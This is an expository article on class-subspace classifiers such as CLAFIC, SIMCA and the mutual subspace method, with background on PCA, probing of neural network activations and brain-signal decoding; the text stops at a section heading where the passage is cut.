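# Class-conditional subspace methods for classification and for probing neural network activations

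## Vectors, subspaces and probes: the background

Class-conditional subspace methods fit a separate low-dimensional linear subspace to the labeled examples of each class, then assign a new example to the class whose subspace is closest, usually measured by angle. A simpler method uses one direction per class and picks the nearest. Pattern recognition engineers devised the first of these methods in the 1960s, researchers decoding brain signals adopted a version in the 2000s, and since 2025 researchers have applied them to the hidden layers of trained neural networks.

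A network's answers can be a poor guide to the information inside it. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after replacing about 72 percent of the training labels with wrong ones. The network identified only 34 percent of new digits correctly. A class-subspace rule, fitted to the network's activations using the same faulty labels, got more than 80 percent right. Understanding this result requires some geometry, one statistical technique and some knowledge of how networks are structured.

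### Vectors and angles

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, stores each digit as a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels. Listing the brightness values in order turns an image into a vector of 784 numbers. A vector of two or three numbers is easy to draw as an arrow from the origin, the point whose coordinates are all zero. The same formulas for length and angle apply to vectors of 784 numbers, though nobody can draw them.

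The length of a vector x comes from Pythagoras: ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²). The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, xᵀy = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_d y_d. Together they give the angle θ between x and y:

cos θ = xᵀy / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Deisenroth, Faisal and Ong (2019), in *Mathematics for Machine Learning*, calculate the angle between the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 2). The dot product is 3 and the lengths are √2 and √5, so the cosine is 3/√10 and the angle is about 18 degrees. Two vectors are orthogonal, meaning at a right angle, when their dot product is zero, and they are more than 90 degrees apart when it is negative.

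Multiplying a vector by a positive number changes its length but not its angle to any other vector. For example, doubling the brightness of every pixel in an image of a digit gives a vector that is far from the original by distance, but the angle between the two is zero. Angle is therefore often a better measure of similarity than distance when overall size is irrelevant. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Introduction to Applied Linear Algebra*, give an example with five Wikipedia articles, each represented as a vector of word counts over a dictionary of 4,423 words. Word counts are never negative, so the angle between two articles can be at most 90 degrees. The angle is 60.6 degrees between the articles on Veterans Day and Memorial Day, 58.7 degrees between those on the Academy Awards and the Golden Globes, and at least 85 degrees for every other pair.

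### Subspaces and projections

A linear subspace is a set of vectors that contains all sums and multiples of its members. In three dimensions, the interesting cases are lines and planes through the origin. They must include the origin because multiplying any vector by zero gives the zero vector. The usual way to describe a k-dimensional subspace is with an orthonormal basis, which is a set of k vectors b₁, …, b_k in the subspace, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Every vector in the subspace is a sum of multiples of these basis vectors.

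The projection of x onto a subspace is the point of the subspace nearest to x. On a line with unit vector b, that point is (bᵀx)b. On a larger subspace one adds up the projections onto the basis vectors:

Px = (b₁ᵀx)b₁ + … + (b_kᵀx)b_k

With the basis vectors as the columns of a matrix B, this is the same as Px = BBᵀx. (The short formula needs an orthonormal basis; with any other, one has to correct for the overlap between the basis vectors.)

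Deisenroth, Faisal and Ong project the vector (6, 0, 0) onto the plane that contains (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 2). The nearest point in the plane is (5, 2, −1), which leaves a remainder of (1, −2, 1) at right angles to the plane. The squared lengths of the projection and the remainder, 30 and 6, add up to 36, the squared length of the original vector. The angle between a vector and a subspace is the angle between the vector and its projection. Haralick, in *Subspace Classifiers*, writes it as cos²θ = xᵀPx / xᵀx, where P is the matrix that projects onto the subspace. In this example cos²θ is 30/36, so the angle is about 24 degrees.

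The squared lengths of an example's projection onto a subspace and of the remainder always add up to the squared length of the example, so a longer projection means a shorter remainder and a smaller angle. The minimum-angle rule assigns an example to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with it, so we only need to compare the lengths of its projections onto the class subspaces.

A subspace that contains x also contains −x, which causes some trouble later. A vector and its opposite therefore make the same angle with a subspace, and that angle never exceeds 90 degrees. A class direction, however, is a single unit vector that represents a class, so its sign matters. A vector pointing the opposite way is 180 degrees from the class direction but 0 degrees from the line through it, so it would fit the line perfectly.

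### Principal component analysis

Most collections of vectors occupy only part of the space that contains them. Images of the digit 8, for example, differ mainly in slant, width, stroke thickness and a few other respects. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and the first few directions span a subspace that captures most of the variation.

In its standard, centred form the method begins by computing the mean x̄ of the n examples and subtracting it from each of them. It then forms the covariance matrix, a square table of numbers:

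S = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ

Each term in the sum is a column times a row, giving a table whose entry in row j and column k is the product of the jth and kth numbers of the centred example. For any unit vector b, the variance of the data along b, meaning the average squared distance from the mean in that direction, is bᵀSb. The b that makes this largest is an eigenvector of S, a vector that S scales without changing its direction, so that Sb = λb. Its eigenvalue λ equals the variance along b. The first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the second is the eigenvector with the next largest, and so on, each at right angles to the earlier ones.

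The eigenvalues can also be used to choose how many components to keep. The share of variance explained by the first k components is the sum of their eigenvalues divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. When Deisenroth, Faisal and Ong ran the analysis on the 8s in MNIST, only a few eigenvalues differed much from zero. A common method, which Haralick describes, is to fix a share in advance and keep the smallest number of components that reaches it. Ketha and Ramaswamy set theirs at 99 percent. Software often avoids computing the covariance matrix, which would take up 18.6 gigabytes for vectors of 50,000 numbers. Instead, it gets the same directions from a singular value decomposition, which factorises the data table itself. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, warn that the two methods agree only if the user subtracts the mean first.

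Leaving the mean in on purpose gives uncentred principal component analysis. It takes the eigenvectors of a different table, the plain average of x times x-transpose:

A = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ

Gordon, Cerezo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Covariance matrix preparation for quantum principal component analysis* that the two tables differ by one term, A = S + x̄x̄ᵀ. That term can completely change the first component. Take a class with two examples, (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their mean is (3, 0), and they vary around it only vertically, so the first centred component is vertical. The uncentred table has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its first component is horizontal, pointing from the origin to the class mean. Both examples lie about 18 degrees from the horizontal line through the origin and about 72 degrees from the vertical one.

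The examples of a class can be pictured as a cloud of points away from the origin. Centred analysis measures from the cloud's mean, so the flat surface that best fits the cloud passes through that mean and generally misses the origin. Uncentred analysis measures from the origin and finds the line, plane or larger subspace through it that comes nearest to the cloud. Gordon and colleagues explain the uncentred method another way, by adding a second copy of the cloud with every sign reversed. The doubled set has a mean of exactly zero, so centring does not change it, and its best-fitting subspace passes through the origin. Since (−x)(−x)ᵀ equals xxᵀ, the copy leaves the table A unchanged, and ordinary principal component analysis on the doubled set is the same as uncentred analysis of the original. Ketha and Ramaswamy do this in practice by adding the negative of each activation vector in a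 class and then running the standard method.

The first uncentred component lies closer to the direction of the mean when the cloud is far from the origin relative to its width. A bound proved by Kim and You implies that the two are within about 18 degrees of each other whenever the squared length of the mean is a little over ten times the gap between the largest and smallest variances. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the alignment is often closer in real data. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) reports near-perfect alignment in practice. When the alignment is exact, the second uncentred component is the first centred one, the third uncentred component is the second centred one, and so on. A class subspace then consists of the direction of the class mean plus the main directions in which members of the class vary around it. Dropping all the directions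 of variation leaves a rule that uses only the mean direction.

When the data is uncentred, "variance explained" also includes the contribution from the position of the mean. In the two-point example, the mean contributes 9 of the total of 10, so a single uncentred component explains 90 percent while capturing none of the variation among the examples. A 99 percent threshold may therefore keep fewer components, and less of the variation within a class, on uncentred data than on centred data.

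### Layers, activation vectors and accuracy

A neural network for classification is a chain of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and usually passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The first layer receives the input, such as the 784 pixel values of a digit. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The layers in between are called hidden layers. The list of numbers that a layer outputs for one input is its activation vector, and every tool described so far applies to it. In ResNet-18, one of the image networks that Ketha and Ramaswamy examined, activation vectors range from 16,384 numbers in the early layers down to 512 near the end.

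Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to make the network's answers match the labels of a training set. Training accuracy is the proportion of training examples on which the answer matches the label. Test accuracy is the same proportion on examples kept out of training, and it measures whether the network has learned anything that applies to new cases. The two can differ greatly. For example, a large network can reach nearly 100 percent training accuracy on randomly shuffled labels, but its test accuracy on correctly labelled examples then falls.

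### Probes, and what they can establish

A probe is a simple classifier built on a layer's activation vectors to test what information the layer holds. In the procedure Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*, the experimenter runs examples through a trained network without changing its weights, records each example's activation vector at the chosen layer, and fits a second classifier to predict some property from those vectors. The property can differ from the one the network learned to predict. In Belinkov's example, the network classifies text as positive or negative and the probe predicts parts of speech. The most familiar type is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio brought into use for comparing layers. It scores each class with a weighted sum of the activations and learns the weights by gradually reducing its errors. A class-subspace probe doesn't need this learning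 stage because its parameters come directly from the principal component analysis.

If a probe does well on examples that weren't used to fit it, the layer contains information about the property in a form the probe can read. For a simple probe, the form is the more interesting part. A network computes all its activation vectors from the input, so no layer can contain information about a digit's class that was missing from the image, but layers differ in how easily a simple rule can extract the class from the activations. Failure is less informative because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes, a linear probe may miss structure that is present in some other form.

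Accuracy figures also need a baseline. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes decoded a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. A flexible probe can also memorise its training examples. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed fitting the same probe to randomly assigned labels and subtracting that score from its score on the real labels. The difference tended to be larger for linear probes than for non-linear ones, which is one argument for keeping probes simple.

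Even high probe accuracy does not show that the network uses the information. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention "leftover" information, which earlier processing leaves in a layer and later layers never use. Belinkov describes an experiment he ran with Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy. They trained networks on data where a certain property never varied, so it could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict the property from the networks' activations.

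Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap for a probe that separates true from false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the activation vectors into thousands of component features and removed small groups of them. Removing features that weighed heavily in the probe and also strongly affected the model's output changed the model's true-or-false answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that weighed heavily in the probe alone changed the answer on 6 percent of statements, and removing randomly chosen features changed it on 1 percent. We can't infer much from one probe on one model about how wide the gap usually is, but the result does show that a probe's weights can't simply be read as a description of what the model does.

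To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the activations and observe the output. Amnesic probing uses the projection formula above to subtract from an activation vector h its projection onto the probe's direction w, leaving h − (wᵀh / ‖w‖²)w, and then runs the rest of the network on the result. If performance drops, the removed information probably mattered, but no change is ambiguous because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probing alone should serve only to generate hypotheses about what a network does with a concept.

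This limit matters less for the network with the wrong digit labels. The claim there is that a hidden layer contains information about the true classes that the network's answers don't reflect, and a probe can show that such information is present. The main alternative explanation is that the information was already easy to read from the input and the network merely passed it on. Ketha and Ramaswamy therefore also ran their probe on the preprocessed input images and on a network with random weights.

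## The first class-subspace classifiers, 1960s to 1990s

Engineers first fitted a separate subspace to each class so that machines could read printed characters. The older technique, template matching, stores one pattern per character and picks the stored pattern most similar to the input. A small change in position can make it fail. *From the Subspace Methods to the Mutual Subspace Method* (Maeda, 2010) gives an example in which a striped pattern moves by one pixel and its dot product with the original, a measure of similarity, drops to zero. Storing every known variant of a character would avoid this problem, but it takes a lot of memory.

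Representing a class by a subspace is a compromise between using one template and using all of them. Maeda's argument for it starts with brightness, which changes an image's length as a vector but not its direction. The images of one character therefore form a cone with its tip at the origin. The cone's cross-section is usually a long, thin ellipse, so the cone lies close to a plane through the origin. Matching an input against a subspace means matching it against the nearest vector in that subspace, so the subspace acts as an infinite set of templates.

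Taizo Iijima of Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory and Satosi Watanabe of the University of Hawaii arrived at this idea independently, as Kurosawa (2007) recounts in *The Engineer's Guide to The Subspace Method*. Both began by running one principal component analysis on all the classes together to reduce the number of features. Iijima published his version in 1963, and Watanabe presented his at a Prague conference on information theory in 1965. Each then ran a separate analysis for every class. Watanabe and four co-authors published his per-class method in 1967 as CLAFIC, short for class-featuring information compression.

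Iijima called his version the multiple similarity method. It became the core of ASPET/70, a reader for printed English letters that the Electrotechnical Laboratory and Toshiba built between 1966 and 1970 as part of a national project. Iijima also blurred the images before comparing them, although most engineers then assumed that sharper images would improve recognition. Blurring makes a one-pixel shift matter less, and it later became a standard preprocessing step.

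### CLAFIC step by step

The whole of CLAFIC fits into three steps.

1. For each class c, form the autocorrelation matrix A_c = (1/n_c) Σ xxᵀ, where the sum runs over the n_c training examples of that class.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of A_c and place the k_c eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues side by side as the columns of a matrix U_c. These columns are an orthonormal basis for the class subspace.
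3. For a new example x, compute U_cᵀx for every class. This is a list of k_c dot products, one for each basis vector. Assign x to the class for which the squared length ‖U_cᵀx‖² is greatest.

The first step uses the same matrix as uncentred principal component analysis. In Haralick's version, the user first subtracts the mean of all the classes together, which moves the origin to the middle of the data set and changes every angle.

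For images of 256 by 256 pixels, the autocorrelation matrix is 65,536 by 65,536. In *Two-dimensional subspace classifiers for face recognition*, Cevikalp, Yavuz and colleagues (2009) describe the usual way to find its eigenvectors using a smaller matrix. If the n examples of a class are the columns of a matrix X, then A_c is XXᵀ divided by n. If v is an eigenvector of the much smaller n-by-n matrix XᵀX, with eigenvalue λ, then XXᵀ(Xv) = X(XᵀXv) = λXv. The vector Xv is therefore an eigenvector of the large matrix, and only its length needs adjusting. A class with seven images requires only a 7-by-7 matrix. The same argument shows that a class subspace can't have more dimensions than the class has training examples.

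### Longest projection, smallest error, smallest angle

CLAFIC picks the longest projection, but other descriptions of the method speak of the smallest reconstruction error or the smallest angle. All three give the same answer, because the squared lengths of the projection and the remainder add up to that of x. If U is the basis of one class, UᵀU is the identity matrix, so the projection UUᵀx has the same length as the shorter list Uᵀx. With r for the remainder x − UUᵀx, the sum becomes

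‖x‖² = ‖Uᵀx‖² + ‖r‖²

and the formula for the angle becomes

cos θ = ‖Uᵀx‖ / ‖x‖

Since ‖x‖ is the same for every class, the class with the longest projection also has the smallest angle θ and the smallest reconstruction error ‖r‖. Fitting also favors long projections, since the leading eigenvectors of A_c are the orthonormal vectors that maximize the average squared projection of the class's own examples.

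The equivalence applies only to ranking classes for a single example. We need the angle to compare different examples, because a bright image has longer projections onto every class than a dim copy of itself. This matters when a system must reject inputs that belong to no class. Fukui (2020), in *Subspace Methods*, describes a version that rejects an input if its highest cos²θ is below a fixed threshold.

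In a small example of the rule, the first two axes of three-dimensional space span the subspace of class A, and the last two span that of class B. The vector x = (3, 2, 1) has squared length 14.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of x | (3, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 1) |
| Squared length of projection | 13 | 5 |
| Squared reconstruction error | 1 | 9 |
| Angle | about 15.5° | about 53.3° |

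All three measures put x in class A. The vector −x = (−3, −2, −1) has the projections (−3, −2, 0) and (0, −2, −1), whose squared lengths are the same as those for x, so it also goes to class A. Pixel brightness is never negative, so the negative of an image doesn't occur in character recognition. But when data can take either sign, the rule can't separate two classes whose vectors are negatives of each other.

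The second axis belongs to both subspaces, so it adds 4 to both squared projections and doesn't affect the comparison. The squared projections differ by x₁² − x₃², so the rule assigns a vector to class A whenever its first coordinate is larger than its third in absolute value. A large shared component can also make both fits look excellent. The vector (1, 100, 2) lies about 1.1 degrees from class A's subspace and 0.6 degrees from class B's, so the rule assigns it to B, but that choice depends only on the two small coordinates. A small angle to the nearest subspace is therefore weak evidence for a class unless the angles to the other subspaces are clearly larger.

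### A quadratic boundary

Two classes tie when xᵀP_A x = xᵀP_B x, where P_A = U_A U_Aᵀ and P_B = U_B U_Bᵀ are the matrices that project onto their subspaces. The boundary between them is the set of points where

xᵀ(P_A − P_B)x = 0

The left side expands to a sum of squares and products of coordinates, so the boundary is quadratic, as Cevikalp, Neamtu and Barkana (2007) point out in *The Kernel Common Vector Method*. The equation has no constant or linear terms, so if a point lies on the boundary, all its multiples do too.

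In the worked example, the boundary x₁² = x₃² is a pair of planes that cross at right angles and divide the space into four wedges, with opposite wedges going to the same class. If the third axis alone spans class B, the boundary becomes x₁² + x₂² = x₃², a double cone around the third axis with sides at 45 degrees. Points inside the cone go to B and points outside to A.

A linear probe can't draw a double-cone boundary like CLAFIC's, because its weighted sums give a flat boundary between two classes. CLAFIC is therefore a nonlinear classifier, even though each class subspace is linear. A linear probe whose boundary passes through the origin puts x and −x on opposite sides, which CLAFIC can't do, so neither method can reproduce all of the other's boundaries.

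### Iijima's weights

CLAFIC treats all directions inside a class subspace alike. An input that lies along the last retained component, in which the class varies only slightly, fits as perfectly as one that lies along the first. Iijima's multiple similarity method gives each component b_i a weight in proportion to its eigenvalue λ_i:

S(x) = Σ (λ_i / λ₁) (b_iᵀx)² / ‖x‖²

If a class has two components with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1, an input lying exactly along the second scores 1, the maximum, under CLAFIC but 0.11 under multiple similarity. Setting all the weights to 1 turns Iijima's formula into cos²θ, which is why Kurosawa counts the two methods as one discovery.

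Maeda shows that the weights come from averaging the squared cosine of the angle between x and each training example of a class. This average equals xᵀKx / ‖x‖², where K is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ after scaling each training example to length 1. Writing K in terms of its eigenvectors gives Σ λ_i (b_iᵀx)² / ‖x‖², which is Iijima's score apart from the division by λ₁. With every component included, multiple similarity is therefore template matching against all the training examples of the class at once. If most of the eigenvalues are close to zero, a few dot products are enough to approximate it.

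### Subspaces centred on the class mean

CLAFIC leaves the mean in the data. A variant called CLAFIC-µ takes it out, and represents each class by a flat surface through the class mean m_c. The basis U_c now comes from the covariance matrix, and the rule assigns x to the class with the smallest value of

‖x − m_c‖² − ‖U_cᵀ(x − m_c)‖²

This is the squared distance from x to the surface. Choosing the class with the longest projection no longer works, because the squared lengths of the projection and the remainder now add up to ‖x − m_c‖², which differs from class to class. A long projection may only mean that the class mean is far from x.

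An example with two classes in the plane shows the difference. Both classes vary only horizontally, class A around the mean (12, 3) and class B around the mean (1, 0). The point (2, 0) lies on B's line and 3 units from A's. It is (−10, −3) relative to A's mean and (1, 0) relative to B's, so its projections onto the horizontal direction have lengths 10 and 1. Assigning the point by longest projection would therefore put it in A, while assigning it by smallest distance correctly puts it in B.

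Centring also loses the insensitivity to brightness that first made angles attractive, because doubling x changes its distance to each surface by a different amount. Centring has still been worthwhile on photographs of faces. In *Two Dimensional (2D) Subspace Classifiers for Image Recognition*, Cevikalp, Yavuz and Barkana tested CLAFIC and CLAFIC-µ on 50 people from the AR database, whose images differ in expression and lighting and come from two sessions 14 days apart. They trained on seven images of each person, tested on the other seven, and averaged the results over 15 random splits. CLAFIC identified 82.8 percent of the test images correctly and CLAFIC-µ 92.3 percent. On the ORL database, where the main variation is in pose, CLAFIC scored 93.6 percent and CLAFIC-µ 95.3 percent, a gap no larger than the typical spread between splits.

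Kurosawa, by contrast, concludes from experiments that methods measuring distance from a mean and methods measuring angle from the origin perform almost equally well if they weight the components in the same way. This is plausible for patterns scaled to length 1 that lie close together, since their uncentred components are nearly the mean direction plus the centred ones. The AR faces vary more widely, which may be why centring made such a difference for them.

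The weights Kurosawa has in mind come from the Gaussian classifier, which models each class as a bell-shaped cloud and divides the squared deviation along each component by the variance in that direction. Components with tiny variances, which contain mostly noise, can then dominate the result. In the 1980s, researchers at Mie and Nagoya universities replaced the small variances with a constant δ. Apart from a term that depends only on the class, their score is

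‖x − m‖² − Σ (1 − δ/λ_i) (b_iᵀ(x − m))²

where the sum covers the retained components. If the retained variances λ_i are much larger than δ, the fractions almost vanish and the CLAFIC-µ distance is left. CLAFIC-µ is therefore close to a Gaussian classifier for classes that spread widely in a few directions and equally little in all the others.

### SIMCA and the rejection of outsiders

Chemists wanted a classifier that could also assign a sample to none of the known classes. In the 1970s Svante Wold introduced SIMCA (Soft Independent Modelling of Class Analogies), which chemists use on data such as spectra, where one sample may have hundreds or thousands of measurements. Vanden Branden and Hubert (2005) describe the method in *Robust classification in high dimensions based on the SIMCA Method*. Like CLAFIC-µ, SIMCA fits a centred principal component model to each class, and each class may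 have a different number of components. But SIMCA tests each class separately instead of choosing the nearest one.

The test compares the new sample's remainder with the remainders of the class's own training examples. Let p be the number of measurements, k the number of components and n the number of training examples, and write OD, for orthogonal distance, for the length of a remainder. The test statistic is

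F = [OD² / (p − k)] / [Σ OD_i² / ((p − k)(n − k − 1))]

The numerator is the new sample's squared remainder divided by the number of directions left out of the model. The denominator is the corresponding figure for the training examples, adjusted because the components were fitted to those examples. The sample counts as a member if F is below the 95 percent point of the F-distribution, a standard distribution for ratios of variances. A sample may pass the test for several classes, which is why Wold called the method soft. If it fails every test, SIMCA labels it an outlier.

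A sample can have a small remainder without resembling the class. In the plane example, the point (1000, 0) lies on class B's line but is far from its members. Wold therefore suggested a second measure, which uses the range of the training examples along each component, extended by one standard deviation at both ends. These ranges form a box within the class's surface, and a combined test adds a sample's distance from the box to its distance from the surface.

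Outliers in the training data can undermine both measures, because they enlarge the box, inflate the denominator of F and tilt the components. Vanden Branden and Hubert show this with magnesium, potassium and sodium levels from 58 soil pits in three types of forest. The basic test accepted 48 of the samples into all three classes and found only one outlier. The classes overlap so heavily that even a good classifier would struggle, but a few extreme samples had also visibly distorted the fitted models. When the researchers kept all three components for two of the classes, those models left no residual, so the test was undefined. Their own version first fits each class to the half or three-quarters of its examples that look least unusual. They list mislabeled examples among the ordinary causes of outliers.

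### How many dimensions?

Every method in this family requires choosing how many dimensions to use for each class. A subspace with too few dimensions describes its class poorly, while too many dimensions make the subspaces overlap, and the shared directions cancel out, as the second axis did in the worked example. If every subspace fills the whole space, all the angles are zero.

Cevikalp and colleagues describe two common ways to choose the number of dimensions for each class's subspace. One is to keep enough dimensions to explain a fixed share of the variance, typically between 90 and 100 percent. The other is to give all classes the same number of dimensions, chosen by plotting the error rate for several values. The variance method is applied to each class separately, so it may keep a direction that describes the class well but is common to all the others. The error plot measures classification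 performance directly, but needs labelled examples to test on. In the face experiments with seven training images per person, CLAFIC did best with only two to four dimensions.

Another drawback of the eigenvalue method is that it can give classes different numbers of dimensions. A vector pointing in a random direction in a 100-dimensional space has, on average, 30 percent of its squared length inside a 30-dimensional subspace but only 10 percent inside a 10-dimensional one. The classifier therefore tends to assign inputs that resemble no class to the class with the most dimensions, which is usually the most varied one.

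More dimensions also require more data. Maeda's rule of thumb, based on experience with characters, is that the number of training patterns per class should be about the cube of the dimension. Ten dimensions would need 1,000 patterns per class, or a million for 1,000 classes, and Japanese uses more than 1,000 characters.

Researchers were still working on how to choose subspace dimensions in the 1990s. Laaksonen and Oja (1996), in *Subspace dimension selection and averaged learning subspace method in handwritten digit classification*, compared four ways of setting the initial dimensions, then adjusted the dimensions according to the classifier's errors. The adjustments noticeably reduced errors on handwritten digits. Eigenvalue weights like Iijima's are a partial alternative. They give little weight to components with small eigenvalues, so the exact cut-off matters less.

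### Fitting the classes against one another

The difficulty with dimensions is part of a more general weakness, which is that CLAFIC fits each subspace using only the examples of its own class. The resulting subspace is the best description of that class for its dimension, but, as Fukui notes, it is not guaranteed to be the best for telling the class apart from others. He adds that CLAFIC's accuracy was too low for many practical uses and that class subspaces often lie close together.

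In 1973, Watanabe proposed removing the overlap between class subspaces. In Haralick's account, the method finds the part of each class subspace that lies in the combined span of the other classes' subspaces, and projects only onto what is left. This changes nothing for the two classes in the worked example, because the shared axis had already cancelled out. With three or more classes, it can make classification worse by removing useful directions. A direction that A and B share but C lacks doesn't help separate A from B, but it may be the best evidence against C. If the other classes' subspaces together span the whole space, the method removes the entire class subspace. A related approach, the Fukunaga–Koontz transform, chooses basis vectors so that projections onto other classes' subspaces are small.

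In 1974, Iijima proposed compound similarity to distinguish pairs of similar characters. For a class A that is easily confused with B, the method adds directions that represent the difference between the two classes and subtracts the input's projection onto them from the score for A. This lowers the score for A when the input has features that distinguish B, even if the input fits A's subspace well.

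Teuvo Kohonen's learning subspace method instead lets the classifier's mistakes reshape the subspaces. It goes through the training examples one by one. When CLAFIC puts an example x in the wrong class, the method rotates the correct subspace slightly towards x and the wrong one slightly away. Kurosawa writes the update for each basis vector as

b_i ← b_i ± α (b_iᵀx) x

with a plus sign for the correct class, a minus sign for the wrong one and a small step size α. The updated vectors are no longer orthonormal, so the method has to restore their lengths and right angles after each step. Kohonen and three colleagues applied it in 1979 to phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, which they represented by their frequency spectra.

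The result depends on the order of the training examples, because each correction changes the subspaces that the next example meets. Erkki Oja and Maija Kuusela removed this dependence with the averaged learning subspace method, ALSM. It classifies the entire training set before changing anything, and it corrects the autocorrelation matrices instead of the basis vectors. If S_c is the sum of xxᵀ over the examples of class c, the update is

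S_c ← S_c + α Σ xxᵀ (over examples of c that went to another class) − β Σ xxᵀ (over examples of other classes that went to c)

The method then recomputes the eigenvectors and repeats the process, until it has made a set number of passes or accuracy starts to fall.

To see how this turns a subspace, suppose a class in the plane has a matrix S with 10 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its first component is horizontal. The classifier wrongly assigns one of the class's examples, (1, 2), to another class. This example is about 63 degrees from the first component. Adding xxᵀ once, with α = 1, gives a matrix with 11 and 6 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere. The first component of the new matrix is turned about 19 degrees toward the example, leaving about 44 degrees between them.

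According to Cevikalp and colleagues, ALSM's speed and stability depend heavily on α and β, which users normally reduce from one pass to the next. They also point out that the shortcut through a small n-by-n matrix stops working after the first correction, so ALSM is impractical for large images. ALSM also relies more heavily on the labels than CLAFIC, which uses a label only to decide which average an example enters. ALSM treats every disagreement with a label as an error to correct, so a mislabelled example keeps shifting the subspaces in the wrong direction for as long as the classifier disagrees with its label.

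In 1989, Oja showed that a layer of artificial neurons can learn a principal component subspace through Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. Such a layer can classify inputs by projecting them onto class subspaces, and Oja tried this on images of natural textures.

### Comparing sets of images

All of these methods classify one vector at a time. The mutual subspace method, which Ken-ichi Maeda introduced at Toshiba in the 1980s, also represents the input as a subspace. It measures the similarity between the input and class subspaces by cos²θ, where θ is the smallest angle between any vector in one and any vector in the other. This angle is the first of the principal angles, an ordered set that describes the relative orientation of two subspaces. If the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, cos θ is the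 largest singular value of UᵀV.

Maeda developed the mutual subspace method for handwritten Chinese characters, where collecting enough examples of every class was impractical. It can build a three-dimensional subspace from one image. The first basis vector comes from the image and the other two from its rates of change in the horizontal and vertical directions, which approximate the effect of small shifts. Maeda reports a test on three easily confused characters, meaning "know", "weave" and "fibre", with 500 handwritten patterns of each. Matching against the mean pattern recognised 75.9 percent, the ordinary subspace method 80.2 percent and the mutual subspace method 82.0 percent. The mutual method's lead over the ordinary method was small, about 27 patterns in 1,500, but it built its class subspaces from the mean patterns alone, while the ordinary method needed all the patterns.

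The gain was much larger for faces, where a video provides many images of the same person. In a test with 100 people, the mutual subspace method cut the equal error rate to a quarter of the ordinary method's. This is the error rate at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. Part of the improvement presumably comes from the mutual subspace method using a whole sequence of images, while the ordinary method uses only one.

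A system that uses only the smallest angle can mistake a photograph for a live face. Seen from the front, a photograph looks almost the same as the face it shows, so the two subspaces nearly share a vector even if they differ in every other direction. In a pilot study with one enrolled person, Maeda and colleagues used the smallest angle and measured a similarity of 0.989 for the live face and 0.977 for a photograph of it that was moved about. With the third smallest angle, which reflects how the image changes as the head turns, the live face scored 0.937 and the photograph 0.204. The live faces of ten other people scored no higher than 0.557.

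## Class-by-class components in brain-signal decoding

Researchers who decode brain signals usually have far fewer examples than the engineers who built character readers, because each example, or trial, takes several seconds of a volunteer's time. The goal of decoding is often a brain–computer interface, which turns brain activity into commands for a device. Electrodes record the signals from the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) or directly from the surface of the brain (electrocorticography, or ECoG).

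Each trial also produces many numbers. Wang, King and colleagues (2012), in *Self-paced brain-computer interface control of ambulation in a virtual reality environment*, recorded 100 four-second trials from each of nine people, who either imagined walking or relaxed. Measuring signal strength in 20 frequency bands at every electrode gave about 1,000 numbers per trial. Lotte, Congedo and colleagues (2007), in *A review of classification algorithms for EEG-based brain–computer interfaces*, repeat the advice to have at least five to ten training examples per class for every dimension. With 1,000 dimensions, that would take 5,000 to 10,000 trials per class, or 11 to 22 hours of recording for the two classes together. Lotte and colleagues add that the shortage mostly affects research, since a patient who used an interface every day would soon build a large training set.

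Recordings from inside the skull (ECoG) are clearer than recordings from the scalp (EEG) and need fewer trials. *Classifying event related desynchronization in EEG, ECoG and MEG signals* reports good average performance after about 200 trials with EEG but only 25 to 50 with ECoG.

### Why discriminant analysis breaks down

Linear discriminant analysis looks for a direction w along which the class means lie far apart compared with the spread inside each class. It maximises the ratio

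J(w) = wᵀS_b w / wᵀS_w w

The between-class scatter matrix S_b is the sum over classes of n_i(m_i − m)(m_i − m)ᵀ, where m_i is the mean of class i, n_i is its number of trials and m is the mean of all trials. The within-class scatter matrix S_w is the sum over all trials x of (x − m_i)(x − m_i)ᵀ, where i is the class of x. The best directions w satisfy S_b w = λS_w w, and the usual way to find them is to multiply both sides by the inverse of S_w.

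With few trials, this inverse doesn't exist. The rank of S_w is the number of independent directions in which trials vary within their classes. Zhang and Sim (2007), in *Discriminant subspace analysis*, note that this rank is at most the number of trials minus the number of classes. For 100 trials in two classes, the limit is 98, so in a space of 1,000 dimensions at least 902 independent directions show no spread within the classes.

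Along some of those directions, all training trials of one class share one value and all training trials of the other class share another, so J(w) is infinite. When there are more dimensions than trials, such a direction almost always exists, even if the labels are random. It separates the training set perfectly but may be useless on new trials.

A common remedy is to run one principal component analysis on all the trials together, keep few enough components to make S_w invertible, and then apply discriminant analysis. Zhang and Sim object that it isn't clear how many components to keep, and that the discarded ones may help separate the classes. The components with the most overall variance aren't necessarily the ones in which the classes differ.

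### Classwise PCA step by step

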